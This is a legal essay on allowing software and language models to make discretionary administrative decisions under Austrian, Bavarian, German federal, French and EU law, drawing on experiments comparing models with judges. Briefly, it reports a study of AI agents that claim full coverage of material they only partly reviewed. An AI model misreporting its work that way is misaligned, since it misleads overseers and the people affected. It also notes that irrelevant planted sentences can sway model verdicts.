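This is much stronger than the usual right to have someone look at the case again. The software's answer no longer exists in law, so the official does not review it. An official who can still see that answer on screen may follow it anyway, so authorities would do well to hide it.

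Objecting can also leave a family worse off. Suppose software grants a family a subsidy of €300 and the family thinks it should get €350. If the family objects, the whole decision lapses, including the €300. Nothing in the section guarantees that the new decision will grant at least that much. Some families will accept the lower amount because they need the money soon.

The objection also doesn't free any pitches once sixty other traders hold permits. The law's only remedy for this is a second power, which lets the authority annul or amend an automated decision on its own initiative within two months of issuing it. Again, a human must make any new decision. The authority must interfere with acquired rights as little as possible, so it could hardly take a pitch away from a trader who had already bought her stock.

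Süleyman Zorba of the Greens criticised this power because it leaves people unable to rely on an automated decision for two months. It does create that uncertainty, but it also helps people who do not object. If software has misread a field in 4,000 applications, most of those affected will never notice. The authority has to find such errors within the two months to use this power.

### The dispute over the Austrian ordinances

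The business chamber WKÖ (2026) supported the law as a way to speed up simple, standardised mass procedures. The digital rights group epicenter.works (2026) answered that AI can make administration more efficient, but final responsibility for state decisions must remain with humans. Its open letter, *Offener Brief AVG*, objected that section 18a does not generally exclude areas sensitive for fundamental rights and leaves the choice of subjects largely to ordinances.

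The longer comment by epicenter.works, *AVG KI in der Verwaltung*, criticised the lack of concrete minimum standards against invented facts and systematic bias, and noted that Austria has no independent body supervising AI in public administration. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, complained that the draft attributes automated decisions only to "the authority", and said a human should bear the final responsibility.

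The most convincing criticism concerns the ordinances. If no minister has acted, the body that wants to automate a decision can authorise itself to do so. Markus Tschank of the FPÖ called this an authorisation kept in reserve. The Greens also complained that nobody in the parliamentary committee could explain which AI systems authorities would use, where they would run or who would control them (Grüne, 2026). One member of the governing parties reportedly replied that authorities would build their own.

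The Austrian government argues that the details belong at the next stage. The impact assessment, Österreichische Bundesregierung's *Vorblatt und WFA*, states that nobody can judge the data protection risks until it is clear which data a procedure uses. That is correct, but parliament therefore approved the whole class of decisions without knowing the risks of any of them. Much now depends on how carefully ministers write the first ordinances.

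### Federal Germany

Section 35a of the federal act still contains both conditions, as the text in Lexmea shows. In July 2026 the federal cabinet backed a bill that would allow authorities to use AI to speed up asylum, visa and residence applications, according to the news agency report *Bundeskabinett* (2026).

Such a permission could cover translating documents, sorting files or summarising interviews, none of which section 35a restricts. Federal officials must still make discretionary decisions themselves unless a federal statute expressly departs from section 35a. The same kind of discretionary decision might therefore require an official in a federal agency but not in a Bavarian city.

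### Whether a general permission satisfies Article 22

A state legislature can lift its own bar on fully automated discretionary decisions, but it cannot lift Article 22 of the GDPR. A law authorising such decisions still needs the safeguards that the CJEU listed in SCHUFA. In its stated reasons, the Bavarian government claims that the new sentence takes account of Article 22(2)(b), and the Austrian government makes a similar claim for its bill.

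| What the authorising law should contain | Bavaria | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to automate | All administrative acts | Subjects named in an ordinance |
| Human intervention by the authority | No general right in the new sentences | A new human decision if the person objects within two weeks |
| A chance to state one's view | General hearing rules, with an exception for automated acts | In the new procedure after an objection |
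| Measures against error | Regular reviews, and unspecified controls for AI | A documented test and continuing checks |

Bavaria's safeguards come from its Digital Act, which the bill left unchanged. Authorities must regularly review automatic equipment for suitability, objectivity and economy, and they must secure the use of AI through suitable controls and legal protection. They also need statutory authority to enforce an automated act immediately while the person is challenging it. This last rule helps a trader if the city orders her to close her stall, but not if it refuses her a pitch, because suspending a refusal does not give her a permit.

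These rules probably do not meet the standard in Article 22. The duty to provide "suitable" controls repeats the GDPR's requirement and lets the authority decide what those controls are, whereas Article 22 requires the law itself to lay down the measures. A right to sue is not enough either, and Bavaria, like North Rhine-Westphalia, has abolished the internal objection procedure in most fields.

Other parts of the procedure act widen the gap. Like its federal model, it lets authorities skip a hearing when they use automatic equipment, and sometimes omit written reasons too. The federal act compensates for this with the duty in section 24 to consider facts that software would miss. The corresponding Bavarian paragraph had two sentences, neither of which imposed such a duty. The Fifth Modernisation Act added a third, which limits what authorities must investigate when third parties object.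 Authorities still have a general duty to consider everything relevant, but this gives a trader a less specific rule to cite.

A Bavarian city can fix most of this itself by adopting a by-law on its market permits that requires a notice, lets any refused trader demand a new decision from an official, and reserves a few pitches until the deadline for such demands has passed. Article 35 would then permit the automated decisions under state law, with the by-law providing the safeguards. A city that relies on Article 35 alone risks losing in court if a refused trader sues.

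Austria's law is in a much better position. The objection provides human intervention and a way to contest the decision, and the ordinance limits the permission to a particular subject. The remaining doubt is whether the two-week deadline is long enough for someone who is ill or needs advice before giving up a partly favourable decision.

### What the German constitution still requires

The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, does not mention automated decisions, and nothing in it clearly prohibits a parliament from repealing the condition on discretion. But two of its guarantees limit how authorities may fully automate discretionary decisions after a repeal.

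Article 19(4) guarantees effective judicial protection against public authorities, which gives the judges' objection constitutional weight. If a court cannot find out why software refused a trader, the trader has no effective remedy, and no state statute can make that acceptable. European law supports the same conclusion. In a 2022 case about airline passenger data, the CJEU ruled out self-learning systems that change their assessment criteria without human intervention or review, and warned that an opaque system could deprive people of an effective remedy. That case concerned screening travellers for terrorism and serious crime, and a court might be more lenient about market pitches, but the reasoning about remedies applies regardless of the subject.

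Under Article 20(2), all state authority comes from the people. The Federal Constitutional Court requires every official act that decides something to have democratic legitimacy. That legitimacy comes partly from how the deciding officials were appointed and partly from the laws and instructions that bind them. Software is not appointed to office, so when a decision is fully automated, laws and instructions have to supply more of its legitimacy.

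The insurance check meets this requirement because the council decided that uninsured traders get no pitch, and the software applies that decision. Discretionary decisions are harder because the legislature deliberately left the choice open. If the council or responsible officials adopted a points system, they made the choice and voters can hold them to account for it. If a model learned its weights from ten years of old files, it is difficult to name anyone who decided that long standing should count twice as much as an unusual range of goods. The city could meet the requirement by examining the weights and formally adopting them, as under the French rule.

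In February 2023 the constitutional court found laws on automated police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg unconstitutional. It warned that learning systems can move so far from their original programming that people can no longer follow their results, and that the state may then lose control of them.

Parliament must also decide matters essential to fundamental rights itself, and its rules must be more detailed the more deeply the state intrudes on those rights. A single sentence covering every administrative act may be enough for allocating a market stall, but is unlikely to be enough for closing a business or expelling a foreign resident. According to the reasons given for the Bavarian bill, constitutional limits continue to apply, so a court could confine Article 35 to minor decisions without striking it down.

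The most practical limit, which is older than any of these statutes, is that an authority with discretion must actually exercise it. A court will annul a decision if nobody considered whether the case called for a different result. In Bavaria, software may now refuse the request of the trader whose hospital stay fell one day short of the city's guideline for waiving late fees. But if she explained her situation and neither the software nor an official took it into account, she should still win in court.

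## Judging whether the rules hold as AI systems become more capable

Software that applies a fixed guideline refuses the waiver to the trader who spent six days in hospital, because it has no rule for the two further weeks she spent at home unable to walk. A language model given her letter might well identify that the reason for the guideline covers her too. If it did so reliably, one argument for having an official decide her request would no longer apply. But some people think an official should decide anyway, because somebody must answer for a refusal or because she is entitled to have a person listen to her, and better software doesn't weaken those arguments.

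### Two kinds of reasons for the bars

Some reasons for the bars are claims about what machines cannot do. Justice Perry, an Australian judge, argued in the Federal Court of Australia's *The Future of Administrative Discretions* that no robot yet has a conscience, and that discretion lets officials respond to an almost infinite variety of human circumstances. The German finance committee made the narrower point about section 35a that software overlooks any fact nobody thought of when setting it up. Bavaria's administrative judges doubt that a probability-based system can give the reasons the law requires. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, accepts that AI sounds like a judge at every step, but denies that it can effectively take on a judge's role. Experiments can test most of these claims, and new models can make them out of date.

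Other reasons would apply even to a perfect machine. The Austrian bar association wants a human to bear final responsibility for each decision. Torkin Manes, a Canadian law firm, reaches a similar conclusion from the old rule that someone who holds a delegated power may not pass it on. On that view, a tribunal may leave research and clerical work to AI, but not the decision on the parties' rights or the reasons for it. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) is about democratic authority and whether decisions that come from machine learning can be truly "public". In *Das Recht auf menschliche Entscheidung* (2022), Mund finds a right to a human decision in the German constitution. She bases it on the authorities' duty to follow the law and on a right to fair procedure that she links to personal freedom and human dignity.

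### Judges and models on the same case

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of people and models. Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A driver had severely injured his friend in an accident, and the judges had to say whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas capped the friend's compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap, so she would get the full $750,000 under Nebraska law.

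The case came in eight versions, which differed in where the accident happened, which of the two people deserved more sympathy, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. Some judges had the rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had the standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The judges had 50 minutes. GPT-5 received the same papers and decided each version 25 times.

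| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges' 52 per cent, which is close to chance, makes them seem worse than they were. Averaged over the versions of the case, they followed the rule about 77 per cent of the time and the standard about 45 per cent. The standard lists several factors, but the experiment counted only one answer as correct, the law of the state where both people had lived. Posner and Saran doubt that this was the only lawful answer. A judge who gave more weight to the place of the accident may have been using the freedom the standard allows. The judges also seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31 per cent of cases although the law called for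 it in 46 per cent.

Section 35a already lets software apply a rule if a law permits it. The decisions it bars software from making are closer to the experiment's decision under the standard. For that decision, the experiment shows only that GPT-5 always gives the textbook answer, not that the textbook answer is better.

Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to testing the purpose of discretion. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they set legal rules against justice in the individual case and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People weighed the law against justice, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide justly. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for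 a party or to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than people.

This is good evidence that the models of 2025 were bad at making exceptions. Newer models will not necessarily do better. In Posner and Saran's experiments, GPT-4o sometimes avoided the cap as the judges did, while GPT-5 never did. But a city would write down which kinds of hardship matter and why, rather than just tell its software to "follow the law" or "be just", and a model may do much better with that guidance.

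*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (*Justice Quarterly*, 2026) reports better results for models in criminal sentencing, where judges have a lot of discretion. GPT, Gemini, Claude and 123 retired judges sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases. Compared with the judges' sentences, the models' sentences varied much less and were closer to the judges' average. The researchers call this average a conservative benchmark and suggest that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges. But it is a weak benchmark, because a program that gave every offender the judges' average sentence would score perfectly without understanding anything, and if most judges punish an offence too harshly, the average will be too harsh as well.

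There is less evidence about officials, and it is less favorable to both humans and models. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compares models with experts who certify disabilities. The researchers found no significant relationship, among either the experts or the models, between how an assessor rated people's functioning and how often those people got the benefit. One would expect the people rated as functioning worst to get it most often. Replacing these experts with these models would save an authority time but would not fix this inconsistency.

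Child welfare caseworkers reach decisions over many meetings with colleagues and supervisors. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that models on their own do not replicate this process, though practitioners thought them useful for finding important signals in case files.

Evidence that AI systems cannot do a task can become outdated quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears public procurement appeals. They got 72 per cent of the facts right but less than 40 per cent of the legal reasoning, and cited a provision that does not exist. These results are weak evidence of what models can do at the end of 2026. A parliament that used such a score to justify a permanent bar would soon need another justification.

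### How consistent the models are

An official who admits only one of two traders with the same record treats them unequally. Software is meant to avoid this, but whether it does depends on what one holds constant when comparing cases.

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models apply written rules to Korean support dialogues. It measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if agreement is no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect. When a model answered the same request three times, kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, and five of the six models reached at least 0.85. Models from different providers agreed with each other much less, with an average kappa of 0.71 when the rules were in English and 0.55 when the same rules were in Korean.

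Thirty-six of the dialogues resemble the case of the trader in hospital, because the client only hinted at the facts that would trigger an exception. Between 43 and 92 per cent of verdicts followed the literal reading, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the most consistent of the six models when the same request was repeated, but its verdicts followed the literal reading 78 per cent of the time with Korean rules and 65 per cent with English ones. Whether a trader who writes that she "couldn't get to the bank for weeks" gets a waiver may therefore depend on which model the city bought.

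A model that answers consistently can still be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked several models 30 questions about ten contracts, twelve times each. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 25 of the questions the same way all twelve times, and four of those 25 answers were wrong. An official who checked the answers by running the software again would not have caught these errors.

The differences between models are largest where the law leaves room for opinion. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract to take a better offer if the other side could be fully compensated. Across 158,388 decisions, the advice differed by about 96 percentage points between model families. In the basic version, GPT-5 always recommended breaking the contract, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9 per cent of the time. Neither answer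 is a mistake, because lawyers also disagree about this, so a city that chooses between two such models is also choosing a policy, perhaps without knowing it.

Irrelevant text can also affect a model's answer. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* describes an experiment in which models changed their answer to a legal question after reading a sentence such as "Red is the best color in the world". Newer models may be less susceptible, but if they are not, traders will work out which sentences get them better decisions.

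### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can write a clear refusal letter, but this answers the Bavarian judges only if the letter gives the considerations that led to the refusal. Posner doubts that it does, and said of AI's legal arguments, in a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations".

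The same is true of people, as *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) illustrates. The paper used GPT-4o to replicate an experiment in which 31 federal judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case. Some judges read about a defendant who regretted the violence and others about one who had ridiculed the tribunal, a difference that was not supposed to matter legally. When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction, GPT-4o upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time, while only 40 per cent of the judges did. That percentage comes from a handful of judges, but across the whole experiment the judges were significantly harder on the unsympathetic defendant, and none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

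Courts have always had to work with reasons that may not be the real ones, but they could test the reasons given for a machine's decision. A city can run the same application through a fixed model again with one fact changed, whereas an official would remember the first application. Suppose the model refuses a trader a market pitch, and the refusal letter gives two late payments as the reason. If the model still refuses her after someone deletes the late payments from her file, they did not decide the matter. If it grants her a pitch when only her surname is changed, her surname affected the decision and the letter failed to mention it.

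Such tests find only the influences that somebody thinks to look for. The city also has to keep the version of the model it used, and repeat the tests if the model's answers vary. Even so, a court with access to the model could learn more about why the model refused a trader than it could learn about an official's refusal from her file note.

Requiring reasons may do less good when a model writes them than when a person does. Lawyers hope that having to justify a decision makes an official think again. Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons had little effect on their models' decisions, unlike its effect on humans. But *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* found that agreement between providers rose from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean rules when the models wrote a rationale first. The effect may therefore depend on the task.

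A letter may also misstate what the software has read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines 774 test runs in which an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, had reviewed only part of its material. It sorts the runs by whether the agent's report disclosed the gap, omitted it or claimed full coverage. An authority can guard against this by logging which documents the software opened. If it opened only four of the nine documents in a trader's application, a letter saying that the city considered all of them is false, and the trader should be able to prove it.

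It is doubtful that authorities would run such checks. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), Broughel warns that agencies whose incentives stay the same may use AI to produce better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. Nick Caputo, whose more optimistic account Broughel was answering, agrees that agencies need the right incentives. French authorities kept quiet about even a simple logistic regression, which suggests that Broughel's worry is realistic.

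### What would remain if machines decided better

If a model chose traders better than officials do by every measure the city could think of, the city would still be liable in court, and voters could still remove the council. People who insist on an answerable official also want a particular person who has to defend the decision.

Anca-Monica Ardeleanu of the University of Bucharest distinguishes human, hybrid and algorithmic authority (*Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). She asks who holds the legal power to decide, where the knowledge behind the decision comes from, who exercises the discretion and who is accountable. As authorities use more AI, officials keep the legal power, but software increasingly shapes what they know and how they exercise discretion. An official who signs a decision is then answerable for a judgment they hardly made, like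 the staff who were formally responsible for Australia's Robodebt notices.

The demand for accountability is therefore a good reason to name the official who approved a system and can defend its criteria, but not to have somebody sign ninety letters. However, this official can tell the trader in seventy-fourth place only why the criteria are sensible in general, and she may want to know why they are sensible in her case.

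Democratic authority also depends on who sets the criteria. If the council debates and adopts a points table, the choice has more democratic authority than when two officials read the applications. A legislature may have granted discretion because it expected people to exercise it. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* argues that the system surrounding an algorithm must then preserve that discretion. But the legislature can change its mind, as Bavaria's has.

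The argument from dignity is the hardest to answer with better software. A person who reads the trader's letter can imagine being ill and short of money, and might be moved. On this view, the state owes the trader that attention when it decides something important about her life, even if a model could predict the right result without it.

The argument from dignity needs a limit, however. The German constitution does not allow the state to weigh human dignity against efficiency, so if every fully automated decision violated dignity, no parliament could permit automated tax assessments, even for people who welcomed a faster refund. Mund's categories include decisions that software may make without any human, as well as decisions that people must make without any technology. Dignity must therefore apply to some decisions more than others, and someone has to specify which.

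A human decision may also do little for dignity, as the hurried interviews in the Polish job centres showed. Many people would surely prefer a quick and correct answer from a machine, with a right to see an official who has time. That right seems enough for a market pitch or a late fee, but it isn't enough for expelling someone or taking a child into care, because the harm may begin before anyone can object, and frightened people often do not object. In these cases dignity justifies a bar on full automation, however good the software becomes.

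### The case for automating discretion

The case for automation begins with the flaws in how officials decide now. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) describes immigration officers who apply their discretion inconsistently, and it finds that organisational pressure and unclear guidelines worsen their personal biases. It also warns that models trained on such decisions may inherit the bias. A trader whose application goes to the stricter of two officials has no remedy, because neither she nor the court will ever find out that the other was more lenient. With software, the city could run last year's applications through the system, publish the results, and let the council debate them before any trader is refused.

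Delays also cause harm, and they may get longer. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If applicants can produce a ten-page objection in a minute and only officials may answer it, either the queue will grow or officials will spend less time on each case, and the bar could then reduce the careful human attention it is meant to guarantee.

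If a model misunderstands a rule, it repeats the mistake in every case the misunderstanding affects. Suppose 100 officials each decide 100 requests to waive a late fee, and three in every hundred requests mention a stay in a rehabilitation clinic. If one official wrongly thinks that such clinics don't count as hospitals, the mistake affects three people. If one model decides all 10,000 requests under the same misconception, it affects 300. Once the authority notices, it can correct all 300 decisions at once, which it couldn't do with scattered human errors. But until then, there are no officials deciding similar cases differently, whose decisions might draw attention to the problem.

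*Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* makes the related objection that tools that rely on statistical regularities can mishandle atypical cases and weaken people's claim to individual consideration. For now, the experiments on rules and justice support this objection.

Officials may also lose the skills they need to intervene. Boughey mentions the widespread concern about "cognitive surrender" among students who let language models do their assignments and never develop the skills themselves. The same could happen in a market office. If software chose the traders for ten years, few officials would ever have compared ninety applications, and a trader who used her right to a new human decision would get one from somebody with no practice.

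Some cases have no right answer. Posner said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." That is persuasive for a prison sentence, but less so for the sixtieth market pitch, where two traders may be equally good and the city could lawfully draw lots, which a machine can do well.

On this evidence, the case for automation is strong when decisions are frequent, the stakes are modest, the criteria are public and a person is easy to reach. It is weak when the law grants discretion mainly to relieve unusual hardship, because the models have been worst at that. It also depends on people deciding at a later stage. In March 2026 Australia's chief justices told judges not to use generative AI for judicial decision-making, though they allowed it as support, according to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Australian Perspective AI and Judging*. Being stricter with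 courts than with market offices is sensible, because automating the first decision is much easier to accept if a human judge can still overturn it.

### Article 22 when officials nearly always agree

In SCHUFA, the CJEU relied on how often banks followed a low score. Such agreement reveals less as software improves.

Suppose software is right in 98 per cent of yes-or-no decisions, and a careful official who never sees its answers is right in 95 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in about 93 per cent of cases. An official who signs whatever the software recommends will agree with it in 100 per cent. Their agreement rates are only about seven points apart, even though only the first official decided for herself. The gap would be much wider if the software were mediocre.

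Courts will therefore need to distinguish officials who agree with a system's recommendation from those who merely rely on it. It can help to plant errors in the recommendations and see whether officials catch them, and to record each official's view before they see the recommendation. Written reasons used to help too, since a discussion of a trader's circumstances suggested that somebody had thought about them, but software can now write that discussion. Australian Public Law's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes AI as potentially the ultimate source of recommendations that overworked officials can rubber-stamp, and considers whether officials have a duty to think that they may not delegate. *Addressing disconnection* notes that courts have treated a human mental process as a criterion of a valid decision, and that process is now harder to prove from written reasons.

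Article 22's wording can still work as AI systems become more capable, because "solely" can still mean that no person really decided. But it distinguishes only two kinds of decision, and most AI-assisted decisions will belong to Ardeleanu's hybrid kind. An official who has good reasons to follow excellent software could keep Article 22 from applying by occasionally disagreeing for show, which would help nobody. It would be more honest for the authority to admit that the software decides and ask the legislature for an authorising law with proper safeguards.

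### Section 35a when guidelines turn discretion into rules

German lawyers disagree about whether a settled guideline can remove the discretion that bars automation. When authorities exercise discretion consistently, through guidelines or settled practice, Mund groups it with decisions that leave no room for evaluation. The main objection has been that software will never depart from the guideline in an unusual case.

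A capable language model weakens this objection. The city could give the model the guideline on late fees, explain the guideline's purpose, and tell the model to look for comparable hardship. It might then grant the waiver to the trader who was in hospital for six days. But it would be choosing among lawful outcomes, which section 35a bars however well the software does it. The bar depends on whether the authority has discretion, not on how difficult that discretion is to exercise, so progress in AI does not change it.

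This makes the rule stable, but it also means that a city that wants automation must replace the flexible guideline with a rigid rule, such as seven days in hospital and no exceptions. The trader then gets a worse result than an official, and perhaps the model, would have given her. Section 35a made more sense when software could apply only rigid rules.

Better software can do more of what section 35a never prohibited, such as finding that a trader is "unreliable". In 2017 hardly any software could have made that finding from a file of complaints and letters. A language model can at least attempt it, and section 35a would allow this if another provision permitted automation. The section would then let an opaque model judge a trader's character, even though it forbids a published table that gives points for long standing. If the rule exists because machines judge people badly, it should forbid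 the model rather than the table. A legislature can avoid this result by refusing to permit automation for such findings, but section 35a does not require it to.

### The French decision when a fixed model is opaque

The French sentence on self-revising algorithms does not exclude a fixed language model, so nearly all of the restriction on using one comes from the duty to explain each decision. The city might give a refused trader the reasons that the model wrote. These would be intelligible and probably more detailed than an official's, but they may not be the real reasons for the refusal. The city would have a stronger case if it had also rerun her application with the important facts changed and could show which of them affected the result. That would still not reveal the weightings that the French code entitles her to. A court might accept it as an explanation, but only by reading the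 code generously.

The word "fixed" is also less reassuring than it was. A language model's answers can change even when its parameters stay the same, because most models choose their words partly at random. Posner and Saran could not adjust this randomness in GPT-5 and had to use the default setting. Two traders with identical files could therefore get different results from the same model on the same afternoon. Although no rule had changed, the city would struggle to tell the unsuccessful trader which rule had made the difference.

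An agent that keeps notes raises a more serious problem. Suppose the city's model writes a summary after each decision and consults earlier summaries before the next. In January it notes that a trader with three hygiene complaints turned out badly. By March it treats three complaints as a reason for refusal, although nobody at the city decided that. Its parameters have not changed since December. But the Conseil constitutionnel wrote about algorithms that revise the rules they apply, not about parameters, so its wording should cover this agent. The city would have to read and approve the notes before the agent used them, or turn off note-taking.
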